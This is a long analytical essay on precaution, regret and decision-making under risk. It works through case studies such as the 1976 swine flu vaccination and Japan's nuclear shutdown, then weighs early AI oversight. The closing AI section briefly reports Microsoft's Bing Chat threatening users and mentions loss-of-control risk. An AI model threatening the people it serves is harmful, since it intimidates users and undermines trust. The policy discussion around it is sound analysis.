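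In the running example, the break-even probability of harm is 0.2, so an authority that estimated it at 0.05 was right to wait. If the harm then occurs, an inquiry may overestimate the probability that the old evidence supported, putting it at 0.25. It will then conclude that the authority should have acted, solely because its own estimate is inflated.

Reminding an inquiry of the original probability estimate could correct hindsight bias, but outcome bias can remain even if the inquiry gets the estimate right. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave participants descriptions of decisions, such as a doctor's choice to operate, along with the chances of success and failure. Participants rated the same decision as better, and the person who made it as more competent, when the result was good. An authority that acted on a 0.05 probability of harm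 would thus get credit if the harm occurred, although acting had the higher expected loss.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people compare action with inaction. In *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, Ritov and Baron (1995) studied people's judgments of hypothetical decisions about a production process. When nobody knew the result, people thought it better to change the process than to leave it alone. But once the decision maker learned that the rejected option would have done even better, people judged the change more harshly than the failure to change.

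Both biases can also count against precaution. After a false alarm, people may think the danger was obviously unreal. But a confirmed harm is usually easier to see than a disproved one, and a measure that fully prevents a harm leaves no evidence that the danger existed. Observers may then mistake a successful precaution for a false alarm. Its calculated regret is zero, yet they may blame the official who adopted it as if it had been needless.

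### Regret theory

Economists have tried to include regret in a theory of choice. In 1982 David Bell, and Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, independently proposed that people anticipate regret when they choose. For each state of the world, they compare the result of one option with what the other would have given. A function Q(x) states how much weight they give to a difference of x. In the running example, a person acts early if

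p × Q(40) > (1 − p) × Q(10).

If Q is proportional to x, the break-even probability is still 0.2. Regret theory usually assumes that large differences count disproportionately more than small ones. With Q(x) = x², for example, the break-even probability is 100/(100 + 1,600), or about 0.06.

The theory can be tested because it predicts some unusual choices. Suppose option A pays the number shown on a die, and option B pays one more than the number shown, except that a six pays 1. Each option pays every amount from 1 to 6 with equal probability, so a person who cares only about the possible payments should be indifferent. But B pays 1 more than A on five faces, and A pays 5 more than B on a six. If regret grows with the square of the difference, the totals are 5 in favor of B and 25 in favor of A, so the theory predicts that people will choose A to avoid the one large regret.

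Early experiments seemed to find preferences of this kind, but many also changed how the choice was displayed. Chris Starmer and Sugden showed in 1993 that people give an outcome more weight when its event appears as two separate entries, even though the total probability is the same. When they controlled for this event-splitting effect, most of the apparent evidence for regret disappeared. Loewenfeld and Zheng later tested a related theory in *Salience or Event-Splitting?* that also depends on which outcomes occur in the same state. Once they controlled for event-splitting, they found no consistent effect of which outcomes were paired.

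An advocate could exploit event-splitting in the four-cell table by dividing "the risk is real" into "real and soon" and "real but later". The loss of 200 from waiting would then appear twice, and readers might favour acting more strongly, although no loss or probability had changed. Strong support for early action in a survey could therefore reflect how the question was laid out. These results weaken the claim that anticipated regret, in the exact form regret theory gives it, explains choices between risky options, but they do not show that people feel no regret.

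In its basic form, the theory also does not predict the action effect. Paul and George would each have been $1,200 better off with the other choice, so Q assigns them the same regret. Zeelenberg and colleagues note that Sugden added self-blame to his account in 1985, making regret strongest when a decision was hard to defend. That fits the football coaches better, but an analyst then has to know what people consider defensible before predicting what they will regret.

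### What voters reward

Most of these experiments use students or online volunteers and invented stories, and many ask what somebody else would feel. Election results show how the public treats real officials. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage.

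In the running example, each unit spent on the measure prevents an average loss of 1.5 units when the probability is 0.3. The measure breaks even when each unit spent prevents an average loss of 1 unit, so a return of 15 to 1 is far above break-even. If that estimate is even roughly right, governments were leaving very good precautions unfunded, and voters gave them little reason to fund them.

The $15 figure comes from statistical comparisons, not an experiment. Governments do not hand out preparedness money at random, so places that received it may have differed in ways that also affected later damage. Floods and storms also have long records, so the figure is of little use for estimating the return on preparing for a hazard that nobody has observed. The election results do not measure regret either, because voters may not notice money spent on a disaster that has not happened.

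### Officials' incentives and the public interest

An official who responds to blame has a reason to wait before the first disaster, when the cost of a precaution is visible and voters do not reward it. After a disaster, the same official has a reason to do something, perhaps anything that looks like action. Job expectations may change this. Ritov and Baron cite earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility showed a bias towards action. Feldman and Albarracín describe a survey of professional goalkeepers in which 25 regarded jumping to one side as the norm for a penalty kick and 7 did not, even though staying in the centre gave essentially the same chance of a save. Because a safety regulator's job is to prevent accidents, people may expect the regulator to act, as they would a goalkeeper, more than they would expect it of an investor.

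The law can strengthen the incentive to wait. Ritov and Baron point out that US manufacturers were liable for injuries caused by their vaccines but not for failing to make a vaccine. In 1987 the only American maker of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus set aside 70% of the vaccine's price to cover injury claims. Under such rules, a company would avoid some measures that save lives even if feelings played no part in its decisions.

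These experiments do not show when an authority ought to act. Ritov and Baron consider the argument that someone may reasonably refuse to kill five people to save ten because the killing would cause more regret. They reply that the decision maker feels this regret and the people who die do not, so relying on it is "a kind of selfishness". If the victims are drawn at random from the same population, acting halves each person's risk of death, and each person would want that. The reply is weaker when acting harms different people from those it protects, as when seeding a hurricane with chemicals would reduce the total damage but move some of it to another town. Fairness is then a reason to hesitate that does not depend on anyone's regret.

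The same reply applies to advocates of precaution. Even if a survey found that everyone would feel dreadful about a missed warning, the measure in the running example would still cost 10 and prevent 50, and the probability of harm would be the same. Public distress can count as a harm, but then so must the distress of people who lose their jobs or go without a useful product because of a false alarm. How strongly people feel also depends on what they regard as normal, and a government can change that by adopting the measure.

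## The historical record of false alarms and missed warnings

Defenders of precaution often cite asbestos, where regulators waited too long, while critics cite expensive protection against dangers that never arrived. Anyone can collect such stories, so it would be more useful to count how many of the precautions governments took were needless and measure what they cost.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

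The main attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 volume of the European Environment Agency's series *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, contained only missed warnings. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

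Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, with four sources supplying most of them. They accepted a case only if a regulator had acted on the suspected risk with a ban, a label or another binding measure, and if later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the activity did not pose that risk. For the evidence, they relied on international scientific panels where possible, then on national agencies, and otherwise on journal articles. Their list of cases gives these totals:

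| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 | coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | swine flu |

All four false alarms occurred in the United States:

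- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the Department of Agriculture decided to have more corn planted because it expected the disease to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because the weather had changed.
- **Swine flu.** In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against an epidemic that never came.
- **Saccharin.** From 1977 the sweetener had to carry a cancer warning, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think that the mechanism does not operate in humans.
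- **Food irradiation.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped approving new uses in the late 1960s and resumed in the 1980s, after reviews had found irradiated food safe to eat.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is no reason to avoid justified precautions. Their count supports the narrower claim that most of the critics' favourite examples are not clear false alarms. The 88 cases are ones that critics had called false alarms, not a sample of regulations, so the four false alarms among them don't give an error rate for regulation. The true number is also uncertain, and would be 36 if all 32 unsettled risks turned out to be unreal and regulators had acted on each of them.

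The comparison lacks a matching count of missed warnings. The agency's editors chose those cases because the warnings had been right. A fair comparison would also need a list of warnings that regulators ignored, including those they were right to ignore. The 11 unregulated alarms are a small start on that list. Health authorities kept recommending the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine when a small study suggested a link with autism, and large studies later found no link.

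A count of false alarms can also miss some of the worst precautions, because the classification records whether a hazard was real but not whether the measure was worth taking. In the running example, a measure with an effectiveness of 0.04 is a mistake even if the risk is real, yet Hansen and Tickner's method would put it under "real risk". That category includes the pesticide DDT, although many critics of its restriction care mainly about the malaria that DDT could have prevented.

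A successful precaution may also look needless afterwards. Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can form cancer-causing compounds called nitrosamines. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture required producers to use less nitrite and add a substance that blocks nitrosamines from forming. Within about a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of nitrosamines. Two critics later called the case against nitrites one of the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. If the measure prevented some cancers, nobody can identify the people it saved. The same lack of evidence also lets defenders of a useless measure claim that it worked.

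Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. They suggest that false alarms do less lasting damage because regulators can quickly notice and correct them. Their own four cases only partly support this. The swine flu and corn blight measures ended within about a year, but the FDA's reluctance over irradiation lasted more than a decade, and Congress did not remove the saccharin warning until 2000. Both of the longer cases had little effect on consumers, who had other sweeteners and other ways to keep food clean. The harm from a false alarm seems to depend at least as much on the available alternatives as on how soon anyone discovers the mistake.

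### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, a US army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of influenza that resembled the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests suggested the virus had infected more than 200 soldiers. David Sencer then directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency.

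The outbreak fitted several theories about influenza. New strains often appeared at the end of one flu season and returned in force the next. Some scientists thought major epidemics came about every 11 years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so another seemed due in the late 1970s. Others thought dangerous strains came back after 60 or 70 years. As far as anyone knew, a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. Sencer recommended buying vaccine for everyone. On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a group of experts, who voted unanimously for the plan. He then asked Congress for $135 million.

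That sum was small compared with the possible loss. The 1968 pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. If an epidemic of that size was the danger and the programme would prevent half the economic loss, the break-even probability was

135/(0.5 × 3,900) ≈ 0.07.

Counting the lives saved would have lowered it further. An official who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of an epidemic could therefore reasonably have supported the programme.

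The virus grew poorly in the chicken eggs that manufacturers used, so they produced less vaccine than planned. According to CDC's *1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, the government's agreement to protect manufacturers from injury claims made people suspect a fault in the vaccine. By mid-December CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, including six deaths. The syndrome was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others. The government stopped the programme on 16 December. Klein writes in a history of the episode that nobody had reported a case of swine flu outside the Fort Dix cluster.

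By then between 40 and 45 million people had received the vaccine. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Long Shadow of the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccine ‘Fiasco’* puts the final number of Guillain-Barré cases among them at about 450. It also quotes the CDC's estimate of one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, which gives the same number for 45 million people. The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent another $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and settlements and legal costs probably added another $100 million. A total of about $224 million would raise the break-even probability in the earlier calculation to 0.11, even though the programme reached less than a quarter of the population.

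Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was not obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. That seems fair for the decision to make the vaccine, and hindsight bias probably made the later criticism harsher. The decision to start injecting people in the autumn is harder to defend. By then British researchers had deliberately exposed six volunteers to the virus, and four had developed only minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease, and the expected epidemic had still not appeared.

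The government could instead have made the vaccine and stored it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, as one member suggested at a March meeting of the CDC's vaccine advisers. A stockpile would have avoided nearly all of the risk to health, which came mostly from injecting the vaccine. Sencer and a few others apparently discussed the idea during a break and rejected it because too many people might fall ill before the vaccine reached them. They had some reason to worry, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before large outbreaks began.

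A stockpile would thus have been a late fallback of doubtful effectiveness, but it was the best candidate for a compromise and deserved a proper comparison. The minutes record no real discussion of it, and Sencer's memorandum to the government did not list it among its four options, so the advisers left it out of the choice they gave the President.

The false alarm led to a national system of disease surveillance and to research on Guillain-Barré syndrome. These lasting benefits reduce the regret a little, although the government could have paid for both without vaccinating 40 million people.

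### Japan's nuclear shutdown

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Within 14 months Japan had shut down all its reactors. Two at the Ohi plant ran from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity. Power companies replaced it mostly with imported fossil fuels, at an average cost of about 3.1 trillion yen a year, or 0.65% of national income, and household electricity prices rose.

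Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for 21 large cities to test whether the higher electricity prices had killed people. Prices rose by different amounts and at different times in each region, depending on how much the region had relied on nuclear power and what replaced it. In the Tokyo region, where nuclear power had supplied 28% of electricity, the price rose 38% between January 2011 and December 2014. In the Chugoku region, where it had supplied 3%, the price rose 15%. Because the government had to approve each increase, changes in local demand are unlikely to explain these differences.

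Neidell and colleagues first estimated how household electricity use responded to price, and found that when prices rose, people cut back within a month or two, particularly in winter. They then measured how deaths varied with temperature. Finally, they found that cold weather was more deadly when electricity was expensive, which makes sense in a country where most homes are heated by electric air conditioners. They calculated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014.

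Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi changed how they presented this result as they revised the paper. In 2019 they wrote that the decision to stop nuclear production had "caused more harm than good". In the 2021 version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, they dropped that claim from the introduction and the precautionary principle from the title. They kept the estimate of 1,280 deaths and added a national figure of more than 4,500. The national figure is roughly 1,280 divided by 0.28, the cities' share of Japan's population, and it depends on the assumption that people elsewhere reacted as people in large cities did.

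The comparison with the accident also changed. The 2019 version compared the deaths from higher prices with a projected 130 deaths from radiation and an estimated 1,232 from the evacuation, a figure that came from a newspaper's interviews with local authorities. The total, 1,362, was slightly higher than the number of deaths in the 21 cities, so the claim that higher prices had caused more deaths than the accident depended on extending the result to the whole country. The 2021 introduction compares the deaths from higher prices only with the 130 from radiation, which makes the difference look much larger.

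Neither comparison settles whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing Japan's other reactors could not have saved the people who died because of the Fukushima accident. The shutdown could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths from higher prices should be compared with the expected deaths from accidents that the closed reactors might have had. If the national figure is right, the shutdown would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years to prevent as many deaths as it caused. That seems very unlikely, though a smaller chance of a much deadlier accident would also be enough, and counting only deaths leaves out the harm to people who lose their homes. Even so, the case against a complete and prolonged shutdown still looks strong.

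The size of the effect is less certain. Prices also rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, partly because oil was expensive in those years. Some of the deaths from higher prices would therefore have occurred without the shutdown. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found in *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023) that the government's campaigns to save electricity after the accident raised mortality mainly on very hot days, as people used less air conditioning. Neidell and colleagues found only small effects of heat. Both studies suggest that using less electricity caused deaths, but their findings differ on when and why. The campaigns and the price increases overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate.

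The deaths also depended on how Japan carried out the policy. Households heated less because heating had become expensive, so a winter subsidy for poor or elderly people might have prevented some of the deaths while the reactors stayed shut. The government could also have restarted the safest reactors sooner. Under Hansen and Tickner's method, this episode would not count as a false alarm, because nuclear accidents are a real risk. It may still have been a more harmful mistake than any of the four false alarms they identified.

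### A week's delay in the UK's first lockdown

On 16 March 2020 the UK government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered them to stay at home. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its Module 2 report (November 2025) that the response had been too little, too late. It cited modelling in which a lockdown on 16 March led to about 23,000 (48%) fewer deaths in England by 1 July. The Inquiry also thought that earlier, milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

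The estimate matches one by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (2021). They fitted a transmission model to data on deaths, hospital admissions and tests, then simulated a lockdown one week earlier. In the simulation, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95% credible interval from 15,900 to 38,400. Even if the model is right, the earlier lockdown could therefore have saved from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

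A week mattered this much because infections were growing exponentially. If a lockdown makes infections fall at the same rate whenever it begins, total deaths are roughly proportional to the number of infections on the day it starts. A 48% cut in deaths then means that infections almost doubled in the final week. In mid-March the government's advisers thought that cases were doubling every five or six days, but they soon revised this to nearer three. Over a week, doubling every six days multiplies infections by about 2.2, and doubling every three days multiplies them by 5. Officials were therefore underestimating the harm from delay while they were deciding when to lock down.

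In *Was R<1 before the English lockdowns?* (2021), Simon Wood and Ernst Wit dispute Knock and colleagues' model, which lets transmission change direction only at selected dates, such as those of government announcements. Wood and Wit rebuilt the model so that transmission could change at any time and corrected two of its assumptions about the timing of illness. In their version, R, the average number of people each infected person infects, was probably below 1 some days before the lockdown, so infections were already falling. They concluded that there was no sound basis for using the original model to estimate deaths under a different lockdown date.

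Their criticism casts serious doubt on the figure of 23,000, but less on the case for acting earlier. If infections were falling before 23 March, it was probably because people had already changed their behaviour, partly in response to the advice of 16 March. In that case, giving the advice a week sooner might have saved many lives without a legal order. The dispute is more about which measure worked than about whether delay was harmful.

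The Inquiry did not claim that an earlier lockdown would have reduced total deaths over the whole pandemic, because that depended on later decisions. Some people who escaped infection in the spring might have caught the virus in the winter, before they could be vaccinated. But if a government is going to impose a lockdown anyway, starting a week earlier adds at most one week of restrictions, and perhaps none if the lockdown can end sooner. The regret asymmetry was therefore unusually strong, even if an earlier lockdown would have prevented far fewer deaths than the Inquiry estimated.

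### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow it in bacteria. Some worried that they might create a new disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria DNA from animal viruses, or genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance they did not naturally have. The group had no evidence of harm and no power to enforce its request, but scientists appear to have respected it.

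The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety precautions that increased with the suspected hazard. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory to a sealed one, required weakened bacteria for many experiments, and kept the riskiest experiments off limits.

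The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978. Tests had shown that DNA from a mouse virus became much less infectious when researchers cloned it in bacteria, and scientists had learned that many organisms exchange DNA naturally. By the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

The precautions did have drawbacks. In 1978 a Harvard group led by Walter Gilbert took its work on human insulin to a high-containment laboratory in England. Its competitor Genentech built the insulin genes chemically, which the guidelines did not restrict in the same way, and produced human insulin in bacteria that year. Genentech's insulin reached the US market a few years later, so the rules do not seem to have delayed it much. But they favoured one method over another for reasons that had little to do with safety.

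The original fear now seems largely mistaken, so the pause was probably a false alarm. It did little harm because officials could withdraw the rules in stages, and being able to reverse a measure is especially valuable when new evidence is expected. Relaxing the rules also helped test the fear, because under strict containment nobody could tell whether the experiments were harmless or the containment was working. Laboratories then did far more of the work with fewer precautions, and no epidemic followed.

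Recombinant DNA research was unusually easy to pause in 1974. Only a few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of them depended on the NIH for money. The scientists who understood the risk had proposed the pause themselves, and there was hardly any industry to oppose it. Pausing may mean giving up much more when many companies are competing than it does under those conditions.

### Forecast and actual costs of regulation

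Even when industry critics of early action accept the loss figures, they often argue that the measure will cost more than its supporters expect. Campaigners reply that regulations usually turn out cheaper than forecast. Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000) tested the campaigners' claim in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*. They compared forecasts with later estimates of direct cost for the 28 environmental and workplace safety rules where they could find both. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for three.

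Campaigners often quote that result, but Harrington and colleagues found that forecasts of total cost for rules from the US environmental and workplace safety agencies were too high mainly because the rules achieved less than planned. Some firms did not comply, or there was less pollution to remove than regulators had assumed, so the benefits may have been smaller too. Forecasts of the cost per unit of protection were often accurate, and were too low about as often as they were too high.

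In the running example, the measure costs 10 and prevents a loss of 50. If only 70% of firms comply, and each firm contributes equally, it costs 7 and prevents a loss of 35. The cost was overestimated by 3, but the break-even probability is still 0.2. If instead all firms comply and a new technique cuts the unit cost by 30%, the measure costs 7 and still prevents a loss of 50. The break-even probability then falls to 0.14, so this overestimate, unlike the first, strengthens the case for acting early.

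Harrington and colleagues found that kind of error most consistently in rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let firms choose how to comply. Unexpected innovation seemed to be an important reason. A government that must act before it understands a hazard may therefore do better to set a goal than to prescribe a technology, if it can measure progress towards the goal.

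Later reviews give campaigners only limited support. In 2005 the US Office of Management and Budget compared forecasts with later findings for 47 federal rules. It found that agencies tended to overestimate both costs and benefits, but overestimated benefits more often. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency published a small set of case studies that found some signs that costs had been lower than forecast, though the data were too limited for a firm conclusion. These reviews include only rules that somebody had chosen to study afterwards. They also mostly cover direct compliance costs, so they leave out products that companies never developed because of a rule.

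Official cost forecasts do not seem to be generally too low, so the critics' fear that direct costs will far exceed forecasts has little support. But an advocate who lowers c because past forecasts were too high should usually lower e as well.

### A no-regret measure on trial

Insulating homes is a standard example of a no-regret measure because it reduces the emissions that cause climate change and is supposed to pay for itself through lower energy bills. The US government has long paid for such work in low-income homes through its Weatherization Assistance Program. Engineers' models predict large savings, but most earlier evidence came from those models or from comparing households that chose to take part with those that did not.

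Meredith Fowlie, Michael Greenstone and Catherine Wolfram ran a randomised trial with about 30,000 Michigan households for *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (2018). They could not refuse the energy efficiency programme to eligible families, so they randomly chose some households to receive intensive encouragement and help with the application. Although the work was free, only about 6% of the encouraged households had it done. They compared the energy use of these encouraged households with that of the rest, then used the difference in take-up to calculate the effect on a home that received the work.

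Each $10 spent upfront saved households about $5 in energy, while the engineers' models had predicted more than $15. Fowlie and colleagues found no sign of significantly higher indoor temperatures, which might have explained the gap if people had taken some of the benefit as warmer homes once heating became cheaper.

Even with the value of lower emissions included, the investment had an average return of about −7.8% a year. Like the measure with an effectiveness of 0.04, the work cost more than it saved even if the climate risk was real. Without the trial, officials could have kept describing it as free of regret.

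The home insulation trial covered one state and one programme, which also had social aims, and the calculation left out possible gains in health and safety. The result could differ for other homes, or with cheaper work or a higher carbon price. Even so, the trial is a strong reason to distrust a no-regret label that rests on a model's forecast. The prediction was wrong by a factor of three, even though insulation is a familiar technology and its main benefit appears on a monthly bill.

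## The case for and against early AI oversight in policy writing

Nobody has run a trial of AI oversight like the one on home insulation, so people who write about AI policy must rely on judgement and analogy for most of the quantities in the table. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from an "evidence dilemma" that 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had described in an international scientific report. Early measures based on limited evidence might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", but waiting for stronger evidence might leave society unprepared or even unable to reduce the harm. In the table's terms, an ineffective measure has a low e, an unnecessary one is a false alarm, and a society that can no longer reduce the harm has no late fallback.

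The dilemma about whether to act early applies mostly to the less certain harms from AI. Bengio's group considered the evidence clear for scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and invasions of privacy. It considered the evidence growing but still unclear for large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control, in which AI systems do harm without a human directing them.

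### The cost of inaction

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models. The same month he requested the study that Bommasani and colleagues wrote. They take no side on any bill, but they write that if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, the costs of inaction now are "extremely high". They are uncertain whether those people are right.

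That sentence describes one cell of the table, the loss from waiting when the risk is real. A reader could accept it and still reject every proposed law, because it gives neither a probability nor the share of the loss that a law would prevent. Bommasani and colleagues also advise policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. Counting only marginal risk makes L smaller than the total harm from, for example, a biological attack.

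Their better argument is about the fallback of acting later. The designers of the internet wrote its basic protocols for a small group of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned of such weaknesses years before, but by the time the internet became commercial the flaws were too deeply built in to remove. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers lose between 0.9% and 4.1% of GDP a year as a result. Only the part of that loss that early security rules could have prevented is relevant here, and it is much harder to estimate.

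Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. They think the US government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight than the law it passed in 1992 to prevent problems from home taping. The personal computer made that law mostly obsolete almost at once. The two lessons are compatible. The government was paying for the early internet, so it could have asked for better security without restricting any private company. The history therefore supports early attention to design more than early limits on what companies may sell.

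### Unreliable probabilities and the worst case

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) questions whether anyone can estimate p. Forecasters can usually justify a probability with similar past cases, as car insurers do, or with a reliable theory. Scientists use both for asteroids, counting small impacts and using physics to work out how often large ones should occur. Human extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no such theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published figures as guesses. In a months-long tournament in 2022, participants tried to persuade each other and still gave very different estimates.

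| Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Experienced forecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

A forecaster's track record does not help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. Their forecasts differ only on rare events, and their scores differ only slightly. Telling which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks indefinitely without anyone noticing.

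This is a serious problem for a measure whose break-even probability lies within the disputed range, but it matters less for others. If the threshold is 20%, every figure in the table favours waiting, and if it is 0.1%, all but the lowest favour acting. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that all the estimates are too high, so they would not accept the second result. But an unreliable estimate can also be too low. They set that possibility aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. That principle concerns when governments may use their power and has no bearing on the size of the risk.

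In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the legal scholar Tokson (2024) replied that this principle would invalidate much of existing law, and that governments have long acted on risks they could not calculate, such as pandemics. He also thinks the estimates have more basis than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. A forecaster can estimate the chance that someone builds an AI far more capable than people, that its goals conflict with ours, and that humanity then dies out, and multiply the three to get the overall risk. Each step has some precedent, such as existing AI systems that pursue the wrong goal, or the species that humans have driven to extinction.

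The precedents are relevant, but multiplying estimates compounds their errors. Suppose the three estimates are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, for a product of 0.1. If each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the product could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.8.

Tokson's main argument does not need a precise figure. He recommends maximin whenever a technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and he calls SB 1047 a small step in the right direction. Maximin seems a poor fit for that conclusion. The measure in the running example improves the worst case because it prevents a quarter of the loss, but extinction cannot be partly prevented. A safety law might make extinction less likely without ruling it out. Extinction would then be the worst outcome with or without the law, and maximin, which ignores likelihood, would give no reason to pass the law.

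An argument from expected loss would serve Tokson better. He cites a survey in which most AI experts put the probability of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. Even the tournament's median of 3% would justify a fairly expensive law if the law noticeably reduced the danger. The case then depends on how well the law would work and what would be lost by passing it. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the danger much if authoritarian states carried on with the research. They also point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so holding it back could lose lives as well as money. Tokson concedes that a regulation might be unjustified if it prevents more benefit than harm.

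### Rules that produce evidence

Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco and oil to argue that waiting does not always produce evidence. Companies in both industries had good internal research on the harm they were causing but emphasised the uncertainty in public. The same argument is central to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). For example, after Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the failure. Casper and colleagues add that a clean record can mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded.

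Casper and colleagues propose separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk.

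In the earlier monitoring example, timely information at a cost of 2 was not worthwhile when the probability of harm was below about 0.13. Casper and colleagues expect the cost to be low, calling the main drawback of a registration rule, some unnecessary paperwork, "practically negligible". If monitoring cost 0.2 instead of 2, it would be worthwhile at any probability above about 0.013.

The example also shows that the argument assumes a fallback is available. Without one to use when early news arrived, the authority would have gained nothing from monitoring. Casper and colleagues answer the charge that process rules lead to heavier regulation by saying that any later restriction would come from officials acting on evidence. That is a fair answer, but it means that most of the benefit depends on officials being willing and able to act.

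A duty to document risks might make AI developers more careful before anyone is hurt. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a plaintiff could use the documents in court. The duty takes away that choice. If courts can then compare one developer's precautions with another's, careless developers have a reason to improve.

### The option to wait

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the strongest economic case for restraint. Rinehart compares a regulator to a company that can invest now or later, so a bill has to be worth more than its immediate costs plus the option value it gives up. He also thinks the US already has a good fallback in the more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, along with consumer protection law and the power to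 recall products.

Rinehart is therefore claiming that acting late does little extra harm and that a premature law would be hard to undo, both of which would raise the break-even probability. Winter and Bullock also expect regulation to be hard to reverse, but they think a government that waits won't be ready to act when it needs to, because it takes years to recruit experts and set up secure testing.

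Winter and Bullock also give an example that counts against relying on existing law. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. Winter and Bullock think a developer could probably have released a similar model to the public without warning and broken no law. Product recalls would not have helped much once attackers had used the model.

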